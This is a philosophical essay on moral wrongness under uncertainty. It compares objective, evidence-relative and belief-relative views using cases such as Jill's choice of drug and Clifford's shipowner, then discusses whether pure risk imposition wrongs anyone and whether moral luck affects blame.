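Graham accepts that Jill should give drug A. In a 2010 article that Spelman discusses, he replies to Jackson that this "should" is pragmatic and doesn't reveal her moral obligations. Spelman finds this implausible, and that seems right. Jill has nothing of her own at stake, and her reasons for choosing A all concern John's life and health. If she gave him B because it might clear up his skin completely, people would criticise her on moral grounds for risking his life.

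Graham's later idea is better. He holds that wrongness comes in degrees, so a conscientious person would accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one. One simple measure of an act's wrongness is how far it falls short of the best act available. Drug A always falls short by 10. Drug B falls short by 0 if it is the cure and by 150 if it kills John, which averages 75. So a doctor who wants to minimise her expected wrongness will give A.

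She will also agree with Zimmerman about every other choice of this kind, at least when the values themselves are not in doubt. An option's expected shortfall is the expected value of the best act, whichever that turns out to be, minus the option's own expected value. The expected value of the best act is the same whatever she chooses (here it is 50), so the option with the highest expected value always has the smallest expected shortfall.

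Mason argues that if objectivists are right that people should sometimes do what is objectively wrong because it is prospectively best, their view is just "prospectivism with awkward terminology". This seems right about what to choose, because objectivists and prospectivists would give Jill the same advice. But they would still disagree about what she had done if she gave John drug B and cured him. Zimmerman would say that she had acted wrongly, while Graham's objectivism implies that she had done nothing wrong, however much she deserved blame.

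Graham also denies that an objectivist doctor has to rely on any part of her opponents' view. In his example, Lopez knows that pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50% chance of making no difference. If she accepts objective utilitarianism, she can clearly conclude that she should press it. Her choice is easy because pressing the button can't turn out worse than not pressing it. Jill has no option that is certain to turn out at least as well as the others, so she needs a rule for comparing gambles.

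Graham says she can take this rule from decision theory, just as anyone applying a moral theory relies on deductive logic. But the comparison is doubtful, because logic doesn't settle how much danger one person may impose on another for a given benefit. People who agree about how bad a death is can still disagree about whether a pleasant drive justifies a one in a million chance of killing a stranger. That disagreement is moral, so a theory of wrongness that leaves it to decision theory leaves out much of what a conscientious person wants to know.

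Littlejohn considers another objectivist reply, that Jill has only a conditional obligation to give A *given that* she doesn't know which drug is the cure. He compares her with a student who ought to study law but is determined to do a doctorate in philosophy. A good adviser might tell the student to choose a highly ranked philosophy programme while believing she ought not to do philosophy at all. The comparison fails because the student could choose law but refuses to, whereas Jill would happily give John the cure if she could identify it. Littlejohn also points out that the objectivist would still need an account of conditional obligation, since Zimmerman's would not work.

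### Clifford's shipowner

Opponents of objectivism disagree about whether wrongness depends on a person's evidence or on their beliefs. In his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief", the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford described a case in which the two views lead to different conclusions.

A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He knows it was not especially well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he thinks perhaps he should have it overhauled, at great expense. But he talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, and that Providence will surely look after so many families. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

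Clifford held that the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe, on the evidence before him, that the ship was safe. Clifford then changed the story so that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many others safely. He thought the owner would be just as guilty: "When an action is once done, it is right or wrong for ever".

There is also a possibility between Clifford's two versions, in which the ship is unsound but reaches port because the weather happens to stay calm. Parfit's three senses of "wrong" give these verdicts on sending her to sea:

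| | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsound, and sinks** | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| **Unsound, but the weather stays calm** | Not wrong if the facts include the weather to come, but wrong if they include only a serious chance of sinking | Wrong | Not wrong |
| **Sound, and arrives** | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

Only the evidence-relative sense supports Clifford's verdict in every version. The owner had the same evidence whatever the condition of the hull, so the verdict on the prospective view is the same. Suppose his evidence made it 10% likely that the ship was unsound and would sink. Count a sinking as −1,000, an inspection that would find any fault as −10, and any repairs needed as a further −50. Sending the ship straight to sea has an expected value of −100 and inspecting it first has one of −15, so he ought to have inspected it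 even if the inspection would have found nothing.

Clifford objected to how the owner formed his belief. But he also imagined an owner who was certain that his ship was sound and still thought it his duty to have it examined before trusting so many lives to it. So a person who cannot give up an unsupported belief can still choose how to act, and the prospective view applies to that choice.

Spelman defends the view that people are obliged to do what they believe is best. He argues that the wrongness of taking unreasonable risks, one of the main reasons for preferring the prospective view to objectivism, is also a reason to let beliefs decide rather than evidence. A man might have overwhelming evidence that a revolver is a harmless replica, but irrationally believe that it is real and has one round in it. If he points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun, there is no danger on his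 evidence, but many people would say that he acts wrongly. A defender of the prospective view can answer that the man is to blame although his act isn't wrong, much as Moore answered about the ordinary roulette player.

But judging acts by the agent's beliefs can excuse too much. Spelman accepts that on his view, if Hitler believed that commanding genocide was best, it was morally permissible for him to command it. He also accepts that an act is wrong only if the agent is blameworthy for it. He softens these results by letting people criticise a permissible act as not morally best. That is too weak for the shipowner, because if the ship was sound, sending it out may in fact have been the best thing he could have done, and Spelman could not criticise the voyage even on that ground.

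A supporter of the belief-relative view could look for the wrong earlier, when the owner still had doubts. He believed then that the ship might be dangerous and that perhaps he ought to have her overhauled, so suppressing this worry may have been wrong relative to his beliefs at the time. Philosophers sometimes call an act by which someone makes or keeps himself ignorant a "benighting act". On this account, letting the ship sail was an unwitting act that followed from the benighting act.

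Ignorance of this kind is culpable, meaning that the person deserves blame for it. According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman holds that people deserve blame for what they did out of ignorance only if the ignorance was culpable, and that culpable ignorance always traces back to an act the person believed was wrong at the time. Zimmerman concludes that people are rarely culpable for their ignorance.

Zimmerman's account makes it hard to blame the shipowner. If the owner thought, "I know I shouldn't be talking myself into this," he was culpable. But self-deception is rarely so explicit. He may have dwelt on the successful voyages, changed the subject whenever someone mentioned the repairs and never asked himself whether he was doing anything wrong. In that case, Zimmerman would have to say that sending the ship out was wrong but that the owner was not to blame. This seems too lenient. The owner had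 doubts about the ship, and he stood to gain money by forgetting them while other people faced the danger. Many people would blame him for letting his interests decide what he believed, even if he never noticed that he was doing so.

The prospective view of wrongness doesn't depend on Zimmerman's demanding account of blame, and it implies that the sailing was wrong whether or not there was a benighting act. Although the owner stifled his doubts, he still had the evidence that prompted them when he let the ship leave, because he knew about her age and many repairs. A shipowner who avoided learning about his ships would have less evidence of danger, but he would still know that the ship was old and that nobody had inspected her, which would normally be reason enough to check.

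### One question or several

People readily make seemingly conflicting judgments about the same act. Suppose Jill gives John drug A and later learns from a better-informed doctor that drug B was the cure. Spelman points out that Jill can truthfully say "I should have prescribed drug B", although it was also true that she should prescribe A. Similarly, if jurors convict a man on strong evidence and later learn that someone had framed him, they might say that they shouldn't have convicted him.

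Parfit argued for using several senses of "wrong" because they remove the apparent contradiction. In his example, a doctor justifiably gives a treatment that unexpectedly kills the patient. The doctor acts wrongly relative to the facts but not relative to the evidence, so both judgments can be kept. Smith traces this kind of solution to moral philosophers of the early twentieth century. People who accept several senses disagree about how they are related. Spelman says that Henry Sidgwick and Fred Feldman treated the objective sense as the most fundamental, while Allan Gibbard and Mason give priority to the prospective sense. Parfit denied that any sense was fundamental.

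Graham calls this the "sense-splitting" reply and rejects it. He thinks that even if "wrong" has several senses, the dispute is only about the one that concerns a conscientious person. He adds that Kantians and utilitarians disagree about this same sense. This point does not help him much, because a utilitarian can judge acts by either their actual or their expected results, and a Kantian faces a similar choice. Littlejohn gives a better reason to doubt that people are using different senses. When someone who knows which drug is the cure tells Jill to give it, the two seem to disagree.

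In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, Richard Yetter Chappell gives each "ought" a different purpose. The objective "ought" identifies the most desirable decision, which an ideal observer would advise and hope for. The subjective or rational "ought" identifies the wisest decision given the agent's evidence, and departing from it shows that something has gone wrong in the agent. He suspects that "What should I do?" means roughly "What should I do relative to the relevant evidence?" and isn't about either of these properties. People who know different things disagree about which evidence is relevant. That would explain why Jill and her adviser seem to contradict each other, although no further fact settles which of them has the relevant evidence.

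Chappell also doubts that conscientious people ultimately care about avoiding wrongdoing. If they did, they would have some reason to welcome becoming so incompetent that very little could be morally required of them, and no conscientious person would want that. He concludes that they care about how good the available options are. If he is right, much of the dispute about choices is verbal. Graham and Zimmerman can both tell Jill to give A and explain that she gives it because she cares about what happens to John.

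But part of the dispute is substantive. Spelman argues that anyone who violates a moral obligation deserves punishment, because violating any obligation makes a person liable to some kind of punishment and moral obligations are always just. He imagines a doctor who kills her patient by prescribing a drug that all her evidence shows to be safe. She doesn't deserve punishment, so on his argument she has violated no obligation. Spelman ties obligation too closely to punishment, since a manufacturer that fails to deliver widgets through no fault of its own has broken an obligation and owes at most compensation. But he is right that calling an act wrong usually bears on how people may respond to it, and two people who call the same act wrong in different senses may be defending different responses.

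People need the evidence-relative sense to make choices. Jill can't follow an instruction to give the best drug, because she doesn't know which one it is. Telling her to do whatever she believes is best isn't much better, because she may be trying to work out what to believe. The shipowner needed to ask whether his evidence justified sending the ship out, and asking only whether he felt sure it was safe would have encouraged his mistake. Even the prospective view won't always give an easy answer. Zimmerman (2006) admits that there may be no very helpful answer to what you should do when you don't know what you ought to do.

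Someone who criticises a risk-taker's decision also needs the evidence-relative sense. A critic who relied on the facts would have to withdraw the charge against the shipowner on learning that the hull was sound, and one who relied on the owner's beliefs would have to withdraw it on learning that he was sincere. A critic who relies on the evidence can make the charge before the ship leaves port. The owner can still argue that the many safe voyages made a disaster very unlikely, or that the emigrants would have faced greater dangers by staying at home. The critic then has to show that an old hull with a history of repairs made the voyage too dangerous to attempt without an inspection.

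## Whether anyone is wronged when no harm follows

Suppose Clifford's shipowner sends out an unsound ship and it reaches port safely in calm weather. On the prospective view, he acted wrongly however the voyage went. But the emigrants on board suspected nothing and arrived in good health. The danger they faced was a pure risk, and anyone who thinks the owner wronged them has to explain what complaint they have against him.

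The law of negligence gives no claim to people who were put at risk but not harmed. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, point out that an employee whose employer endangered but didn't injure him can't sue to vindicate his right to reasonable physical security or to punish the employer's recklessness. They think this makes the law inconsistent, because two elements of the tort, the duty of care and the unreasonable conduct that breaches it, suggest that careless conduct is actionable in itself. They propose letting people sue over the unreasonable risk alone. But courts couldn't realistically hear a case about every careless lane change, so the present rule may exist for practical reasons and is weak evidence about morality.

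Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger infringes the stranger's rights even if the chamber is empty. No amount of pleasure could justify the game, the stranger or a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the player. Smith treats these as typical but defeasible signs that someone has infringed a right. But they can have other explanations. A bystander may use force to defend the stranger's ordinary right not to be killed because, for all he knows, the gun is about to fire. Punishment doesn't require a wronged individual either, since the state punishes tax evasion, which wrongs nobody in particular.

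Better evidence comes from what would happen if the stranger found out the next morning. His neighbours might be as appalled as he was, but he could demand an apology, and they couldn't forgive the player on his behalf. His distress at the news doesn't explain this, because he would be distressed about what the player did to him during the night. According to Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of an article by John Oberdiek, Oberdiek similarly thinks that a pedestrian narrowly missed by a drunk driver could truthfully tell the driver "your act wronged me", even if she suffers no injury or distress.

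### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The simplest explanation of her complaint would be that the risk harmed her. Claire Finkelstein defended this idea in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) by appealing to people's preferences. Passengers would rather fly in a plane with a sound engine than one with a neglected engine, so putting them in the second plane frustrates that preference and makes their lives go worse in one respect. On Finkelstein's view, this is true even if the plane lands safely.

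The preference account has the advantage that people can frustrate one another's preferences without anyone noticing. But a baby on the plane has no preferences about engines, and a thrill-seeker might prefer the dangerous flight. The airline still seems to treat both of them as badly as it treats the other passengers. Most people would also rather face no danger than some, so the account seems to imply that they harm one another all day long. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou admits that such accounts are widely unpopular but defends the claim that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm.

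In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that to harm someone is to set back an interest, meaning something in which that person has a stake. Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, which means being treated as moral equals, and that an attacker sets this interest back by making someone a target. In her example, a daughter aims at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car blocks her view and she can't go through with it. Placani thinks the mother is worse off even though she is unhurt, because her daughter has denied her equal worth.

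This seems to explain well why the mother has a complaint, but less well why risk is a harm. If someone had secretly unloaded the daughter's gun, her mother would have been in no danger, but the insult would have been the same. The harm, if there was one, came mostly from the attempt on her life, not from the risk.

Placani also limits her argument to people who impose a risk in order to cause harm. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more dangerous but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A man who plays Russian roulette for the thrill may be more like Martin than like the daughter, and Lara, who drives home drunk, doesn't even want the danger. Placani thinks reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but she doesn't try to establish which ones do.

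She presents Heidi Hurd and Stephen Perry (not the co-author of *Negligence Without Harm*) as opposite extremes in this debate. Hurd denies that a risk can be a wrong, while Perry accepts that imposing a risk might be a wrong but denies that it is a harm.

Hurd argues that "to risk is to risk a wrong", so calling the risk itself a wrong would be circular. The wrong would be a chance of a wrong, which might itself be only another chance of a wrong. Placani replies by distinguishing the harm of being put at risk from the harm that may result. A broken leg can be defined without mentioning risk, so the wrong of risking can be defined without circularity as exposing someone to an unreasonable chance of such injuries. Another Jotwell review names Hurd among the sceptics who doubt that negligence can be morally wrong when the agent was unaware of the danger. That doubt doesn't apply to Lara, who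 knew she was drunk, or to the shipowner, who had suspected that his ship was unsound.

Separating the two harms leads to another difficulty. If Ann breaks her leg because somebody endangered her, she seems to have suffered the break, the risk of the break, the risk of that risk and so on. Placani answers that the harm of the injury includes the harm of the risks that led to it, much as a plant includes the seed it grew from. This fits badly with her own account. If an attacker breaks Ann's leg, the insult to her dignity remains, and she has more to complain about than if she had slipped on ice. Placani could instead say that Ann suffered two different harms.

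Perry thinks that harming someone means setting back a core interest, such as life, health, bodily integrity or dignity. People also have an interest in others not endangering them, but only because they have an interest in not getting hurt. A mere risk affects only this derivative interest, so on his view it does no harm. Placani objects that he assumes from the start that a risk sets back no core interest. She also argues that an attacker sets back the victim's dignity, which is on Perry's own list. Her reply is fair in the case of the daughter with the gun, but Perry's view is much more convincing about careless risks. It's hard to say what a pedestrian on Lara's route lost except some safety, and safety matters because injuries do.

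Thomas Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, discusses a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without the pedestrian noticing. Rowe argues that the risk itself could not have interfered with the pedestrian's interests. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that an objective risk can be a harm, given the right understanding of objective probability. His example of a pure risk is a woman whose heart condition could kill her under stress, but who never experiences such stress and never learns of the condition. She seems worse off than she would have been with a healthy heart, and her heart was in a different physical state from a healthy one. Nothing similar is true of the sleeping stranger, because neither his body nor the gun was in a state that was going to kill him.

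Some critics count only the effects of a risk as harms. If a pedestrian sees Lara coming, jumps out of the way and shakes for an hour, the danger has harmed the pedestrian. But pure risks have no such effects by definition. Bowen (2021), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases. Since risk matters morally in many more cases than that, he concludes that harmfulness can't explain why it matters.

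This seems right, but it doesn't show that pure risks wrong nobody. Someone who reads your diary while you are out and puts it back has wronged you, even if you never find out and your life goes on as before. A person exposed to a pure risk may have the same kind of complaint.

### Closing off safe options

Oberdiek appeals to Joseph Raz's idea that people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options. Laying a trap on a path makes walking there an unacceptable option, and Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk takes away safe options in the same way. In one of his cases, a gunman you are unaware of fires at you and narrowly misses. You could not safely have moved to your left, so the gunman restricted your freedom of movement.

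Placani finds it odd to describe attempted murder as taking away the victim's options. The victim would complain that somebody had tried to kill her, and it would hardly matter to her that she couldn't safely have stepped to the left. Placani also imagines someone shooting at a person in a coma. The patient wasn't going to move, so the shot takes away none of her options, yet it surely matters morally. The first objection is not decisive, because the intention to kill could add to a wrong that also exists in cases of carelessness. The second is more serious, and it also applies to babies and people under anaesthetic.

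Anthony Sebok, who wrote the Jotwell review, imagines pulling the trigger of a six-chamber revolver loaded with one round while you eat dinner. If the chamber is empty and you notice nothing, your options are the same as before, and he can't see how this reduced your autonomy.

Oberdiek could answer that a temporary loss of freedom is still a loss. If someone locks your bedroom door at midnight and unlocks it at six, you were confined all night even if you slept through it. But in Sebok's case you did not lose any options, even temporarily. A real trap would have hurt you if you had taken a certain path, but the chamber under the hammer was empty, so you would have been safe whatever you did.

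Lara's case is more like the trap, because a pedestrian who stepped into the road at the wrong moment would have died. But a sober bus driver also makes it deadly to step into the road at the wrong moment, and nobody thinks he wrongs the people on the pavement. Oberdiek accepts that many risks are justified on balance. To explain why Lara's drive wrongs people and the bus driver's doesn't, he needs to distinguish reasonable restrictions from unreasonable ones, and he can't do that by appealing to the loss of options.

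### The toaster problem

Perhaps people have a right that others not put them at risk, even when the risk leads to no harm or loss of freedom. Smith shows how hard it is to state this right. When your neighbour uses his toaster, there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that he will start a fire that kills you. If you had a right against every risk of harm, he would infringe it whenever he made toast.

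The obvious solution is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000, but Smith thinks it would still be permissible to use force to stop some people who impose smaller risks. Suppose, for example, a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. Only one revolver is loaded, with a single round in its six chambers, so the chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000, and under this threshold the man doesn't violate the stranger's rights. If the threshold were lower, he could stay below it by using more revolvers.

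A threshold also gives odd results when a risk falls on many people. In an example Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which would expose one neighbour to a one in a thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which would expose a million people to a one in a million chance each. Only the risk to the neighbour exceeds the threshold, so if nothing else matters, he ought to choose the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, the probability that dumping the chemical in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

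McCarthy responds by accepting a right against all risk but denying that it is always wrong to infringe a right. If you suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking medicine from someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask, you may take it even though it belongs to him. Likewise, your neighbour may make toast even though doing so infringes your right. But you need the medicine to survive, while your neighbour only slightly prefers toast to bread. If such a slight preference can justify infringing a right, the right is hardly worth having. This objection is known as "the cheapening of rights".

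McCarthy also has to explain why people may make toast but may not play roulette with 100,000 revolvers. He suggests that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast merely foresees one. Smith gives two counterexamples. In the first, somebody offers a slice of toast to a man whose toaster is broken if he will play the revolver game. He plays only for the toast, but his act is hardly any better than the original player's. In the second, a spiteful man uses his toaster purely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of death. His motive is nasty, but it would be absurd for the neighbour to break the man's fingers to stop him.

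### What would normally happen

Smith's own solution is to measure risk differently. If the game with the 100,000 revolvers killed the stranger, the death would need no special explanation. The round had to be in some chamber, and it was no odder for it to be in that one than in any other. Smith compares this with a lottery, where any particular set of winning numbers is improbable but needs no more explanation than any other. But if a man killed his neighbour by making toast, everyone would want to know what had gone wrong. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, something flammable was next to the toaster, and he had left the house.

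Smith calls this second measure "normic" risk. He ranks the ways the world might go by how normal they are, starting at zero for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm, given an action, is the gap in rank between the most normal cases in which someone performs the action and the most normal cases in which it causes the harm. For roulette the gap is zero, however many revolvers there are, so the normic risk is as high as possible. For toast the gap is large. Smith proposes that people have a right against any action for which this gap is below some threshold.

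| Right against | Making toast | Roulette with 100,000 revolvers |
|---|---|---|
| **Any risk of harm** | Infringes it | Infringes it |
| **A probability of harm above one in 500,000** | Does not infringe it | Does not infringe it |
| **A high normic risk of harm** | Does not infringe it | Infringes it |

Only the bottom row matches what most people think about both cases. Smith still gives probability some role. He accepts that doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk in one ordinary sense of "risk", which may be why roulette with more revolvers is less bad.

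The new measure also handles the river case, at least as people would normally imagine it. If the people downstream use the water and a harmful amount of the chemical might reach them, any one of them falling ill would need no special explanation. Dumping the chemical in the river would therefore infringe a million people's rights, compared with one person's for the pond.

But suppose the river runs through private land behind a high fence, and trespassers face prosecution. An injury would then need explaining, because somebody would have had to climb the fence. Smith accepts that dumping the poison in the river could now be the better choice, even if the chance that it will harm somebody is still above 60%. He thinks no theory based only on individual rights can do better, and that anyone who rejects this conclusion must appeal to other considerations. That is a large concession, because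 a person deciding where to dump a poison ought to care a great deal about whether it will probably hurt someone.

His view also seems to count some ordinary activities as violations of rights. People with slight colds go shopping, and now and then one of them must infect a frail stranger who dies. Such a death would need little explanation, because colds commonly spread in shops and can be dangerous to frail people. The normic risk therefore seems high, although the probability is tiny and few people would say the shopper violated anyone's rights.

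Smith explains only tentatively why normality should matter morally. If a man kills a neighbour by making toast, much of the responsibility lies with faulty wiring or a gas leak that he knew nothing about. If the revolver fires, the player is fully responsible. This explanation is plausible for the cases Smith discusses. It also gives the right result for Lara, because her drunkenness would have been enough to explain her hitting someone, whereas a sober driver's accident usually needs a further explanation, such as a child running out from behind a van.

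The result depends on how much of the situation the description of the act includes. If the right description is "firing a revolver whose round is in another chamber", death would be a very abnormal outcome. Smith admits that a complete theory would need a principled way of choosing the description. The natural choice is to include only what the player had evidence for, but then the stranger's complaint depends on what someone else knew. That may be acceptable, because a complaint about a pure risk is about how someone was willing to treat you, and that depends on what he had reason to believe.

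### Frick's account of wronging

Frick supports his distinction between acting wrongly and wronging someone with an account of what wronging is, which begins with an example from Feinberg. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. This is permissible, but it infringes the owner's property rights, so the hiker has to pay for the furniture afterwards. Even so, Frick thinks it would be strange to say that the hiker wronged the owner or needs his forgiveness.

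In his view, wronging someone also damages a relationship. This relationship consists of the basic goodwill that everyone owes to everyone else, such as hoping that a stranger's life goes well. The wronged person may withdraw some of this goodwill and feel resentment that would otherwise be out of place.

To explain why the hiker does no such damage, Frick asks whether the owner could permissibly have refused. If the decision had been up to him, it would have been wrong to let the hiker freeze for the sake of some chairs. So the hiker did nothing that the owner, had he been fully moral, would not have agreed to. A large man on a bridge, by contrast, may refuse to let anyone push him in front of a trolley to save five people. On Frick's account, you wrong someone if you infringe a right of theirs and they could permissibly and rationally have refused to let you do so. (The word "rationally"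 covers someone who kicks a colleague under the table to stop her falling asleep in front of her boss. She could permissibly refuse the kick, but it would be silly to.)

Frick gives two reasons why a person may refuse a sacrifice that someone else is permitted to impose on her. People may give their own interests extra weight, and some sacrifices are so great that morality can't require anyone to agree to them. Someone might have to accept losing a little finger to save five lives, but she wouldn't have to accept losing her own life.

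The test also suggests a different answer to the toaster problem. Suppose McCarthy is right that every risk infringes a right. It would still be wrong for you to refuse to let your neighbour make toast because of a one-in-billions chance of a fire, so he infringes your right without wronging you. If his toaster does burn down your house, he may owe you compensation, as the hiker does. However, you could certainly refuse to let someone fire one of 100,000 revolvers at you for fun.

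The difference between these two refusals needs explaining, because with enough revolvers the game would be safer than making toast. Robert Nozick suggested that activities like mining and driving are different because they have value for society or are a normal part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast wouldn't become like Russian roulette if hardly anyone owned a toaster. A better explanation may be that everyone gains from a general freedom to run tiny risks in ordinary life, while nobody gains in this way from a general freedom to point guns at sleeping people. People who never make toast would still benefit from the first freedom when they light candles or keep dogs.

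If people have a right against unreasonable danger, Lara wronged a pedestrian by driving past drunk, though only slightly, because the pedestrian could have refused to let her do so. Suppose there were two hundred people on her route and the 2% chance of a death was spread evenly among them. Each faced a one in 10,000 chance of dying. With two thousand people and the same total risk, each would have faced a one in 100,000 chance. The drive would have been just as dangerous, but each person would have had less to complain about, so we can't tell how wrong it was to drive from the size of any one person's complaint.

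There may also have been nobody on the road. Lara's evidence may have supported a 2% chance of killing someone because people often walk home that way at night, even though all of them had stayed in. On the prospective view, she would still have acted wrongly, but it's hard to name anyone she wronged. Frick accepts that an act can be wrong without wronging anybody, and has argued elsewhere that this is true of some choices affecting future people.

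The actual outcome matters much more to how seriously someone was wronged. No number of near misses adds up to an infringement of the right against physical harm, so Frick thinks Ursula wronged people more seriously than Rita did, although Rita imposed twenty times the risk. He says Ursula "did a worse thing" than Lara from the point of view of the people affected, but didn't behave worse as an agent.

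Frick's account is less clear about accidents. Suppose that a careful, sober driver kills a child who runs into the road. If the test is whether the child could have refused to let the driver run her over, he wronged her, because she could have. If it is whether she could have refused to let him drive carefully down her street, she probably could not, so he didn't wrong her. Frick's other remarks don't settle whether he did. Frick says that people resent an "unjustified injury", which suggests that the driver wronged the child only if he was at fault, but he also thinks that you wrong the large man by pushing him off the bridge even when doing so is permissible. The large man, though, dies because someone deliberately chose to use him, and the careful driver made no such choice. It seems better to say that the driver harmed the child, and perhaps infringed her right, without wronging her.

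### Whether a death is a second wrong

We could say that Ursula performed two wrong acts, driving drunk and killing a child, while Lara performed only the first. Or we could say that both women performed the same wrong act, but that Ursula's victim has a far graver complaint than anyone has against Lara.

In "Imposing Risks", Thomson assesses turning on the stove separately from causing the death, which favours the first description. Ursula would have failed both assessments.

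Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, gives a reason to prefer the second. She criticises legal theorists for treating imposing a risk and imposing a harm as two kinds of conduct, when they are the same conduct seen at different times. Before a drive, we can ask only how dangerous it is, and afterwards we can also ask whom it hurt. She argues that the occurrence of harm therefore can't help separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, though it can help decide who should be compensated. Fried is mainly concerned with useful activities that unavoidably endanger people, but the point about timing applies just as well to drunk driving.

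Ursula and Lara made the same wrong choices. Both chose to drink, to take the car and to keep going. If Ursula had seen the child lying in the road and driven off without calling for help, that would have been a further wrong act, because she would have had another decision to make. The collision itself gave her no new decision, so it is misleading to count the killing as a second wrong act, at least for anyone who thinks that wrongness depends on the evidence at the time of choice.

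The child may still have suffered two wrongs. Ursula exposed her to an unreasonable danger, as she did everyone else on the route, and then killed her. Or perhaps the killing absorbs the first wrong, so that she suffered only one, just as Placani thinks an injury absorbs the risk that led to it. Which view is right matters little, as long as Ursula's recklessness affects the complaint against her. The parents of a child killed by a careful driver have lost as much as the parents of Ursula's victim, but they don't have the same complaint against the driver.

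Counting wrongful acts and comparing people's complaints can give opposite results. Suppose Lara drives home drunk on fifty nights, with the same 2% risk of killing somebody each time. The chance that she will kill at least one person is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, but she never does. Ursula drives drunk once and kills a child. Lara has acted wrongly fifty times and Ursula once, but nobody on Lara's road has a complaint as serious as the child's.

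## Whether outcomes change how much blame is deserved

Ursula killed a child, and the child's parents have a complaint against her that nobody has against Lara. It doesn't follow that Ursula deserves more blame, since both women took the same risk.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) argued that ordinary moral thinking conflicts with itself about such cases. One side of the conflict is the Control Principle, which implies that two people deserve the same judgment if they differ only in ways that neither controlled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the principle with an example in which you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes when you find out that somebody pushed her.

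However, most people judge without hesitation that outcomes do affect blame. A driver who has neglected his brakes will reproach himself slightly if nothing happens, and far more if he can't stop in time to avoid hitting a child. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the tap running knows, as he races upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned but has only been careless if it hasn't.

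Nagel thought judgments of blame that depend on outcomes were real moral judgments, not passing reactions, because people can say in advance how their verdict will depend on the result. But he didn't think these judgments simply refuted the Control Principle, because whenever we discover a new way in which someone lacked control, that seems to matter too. He offered no solution to this conflict.

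### Ranking the three drivers

Nagel suggested that in cases of negligence and attempted crime, blame seems to correspond to a person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would make Lara blameless, because she caused no harm. People who believe in outcome luck would do better to say that a death multiplies the blame a driver already deserves.

Frick's third driver, Rita, ran a 40% risk of killing someone but hurt nobody. Suppose her fault is five times as great as the other drivers'. If causing a death multiplies blame by ten, as someone who thinks outcomes change blame might hold, then one of the other drivers who killed someone would deserve twice as much blame as Rita.

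| | Risk of killing someone | Outcome | Blame if only fault counts | Blame if a death multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lara** | 2% | Nobody hurt | 1 | 1 |
| **Ursula** | 2% | A child dies | 1 | 10 |
| **Rita** | 40% | Nobody hurt | 5 | 5 |

If a death only tripled the blame, Ursula would score 3 and Rita would still deserve more blame. So people who believe in outcome luck can blame either woman more, while people who reject it must blame Rita more.

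Rita's case helps show how much the outcome matters. Comparing Ursula with Lara can't show this, because they are equally at fault and even a tiny effect of the outcome would make Ursula more blameworthy. But both ways of ranking Ursula and Rita are hard to accept. Blaming Ursula more implies that bad luck can outweigh a much greater disregard for other people's lives. Anyone who blames Rita more has to tell the child's parents that the woman who killed their daughter deserves less blame than a stranger who hurt nobody.

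### What resentment and guilt show

The legal philosopher Michael Moore points out that we resent people who succeed in causing harm more than people who try and fail, and that we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation for these emotions is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

One reply is that harm is evidence of fault. We rarely know how determined an attacker was or how drunk a driver was, so we judge partly by results. Suppose that, as far as you know, a driver was equally likely to be as drunk as Lara or as drunk as Rita. If you then learn that she killed someone, the probability that she was as drunk as Rita rises to about 95% (0.40 divided by 0.42), which gives you good reason to think worse of her. On this account, the difference in blame should disappear once we know that two drivers were equally reckless, a prediction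 that psychologists have tested.

Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, distinguishes luck in deserving blame from luck in receiving it, as when someone escapes blame because nobody finds out what she did. He holds that a fair judgment of a decision must consider what the agent knew, and what she should have taken the trouble to find out, when she decided. Someone who drives through a city at eighty miles an hour can't defend herself by saying that she didn't mean to hit anyone, whether or not she hits someone.

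These replies weaken the argument from emotions, but many people still feel that Ursula is more to blame even when told that she and Lara are exactly alike. They may not have fully taken in that stipulation, or they may be responding to something other than Ursula's fault.

Michael Moore also questions the Control Principle. He thinks that in ordinary speech we call a result lucky when it is freakish, not whenever something outside the agent's control contributed to it. If an unexpected, violent wind blows a gunman's bullet off course, the intended victim's survival is a matter of luck. But if there is no such wind and the bullet hits, we would not call the death a matter of luck, even though the gunman had no control over the weather. On this view, moral judgments can depend on normal results but should not depend on freakish ones.

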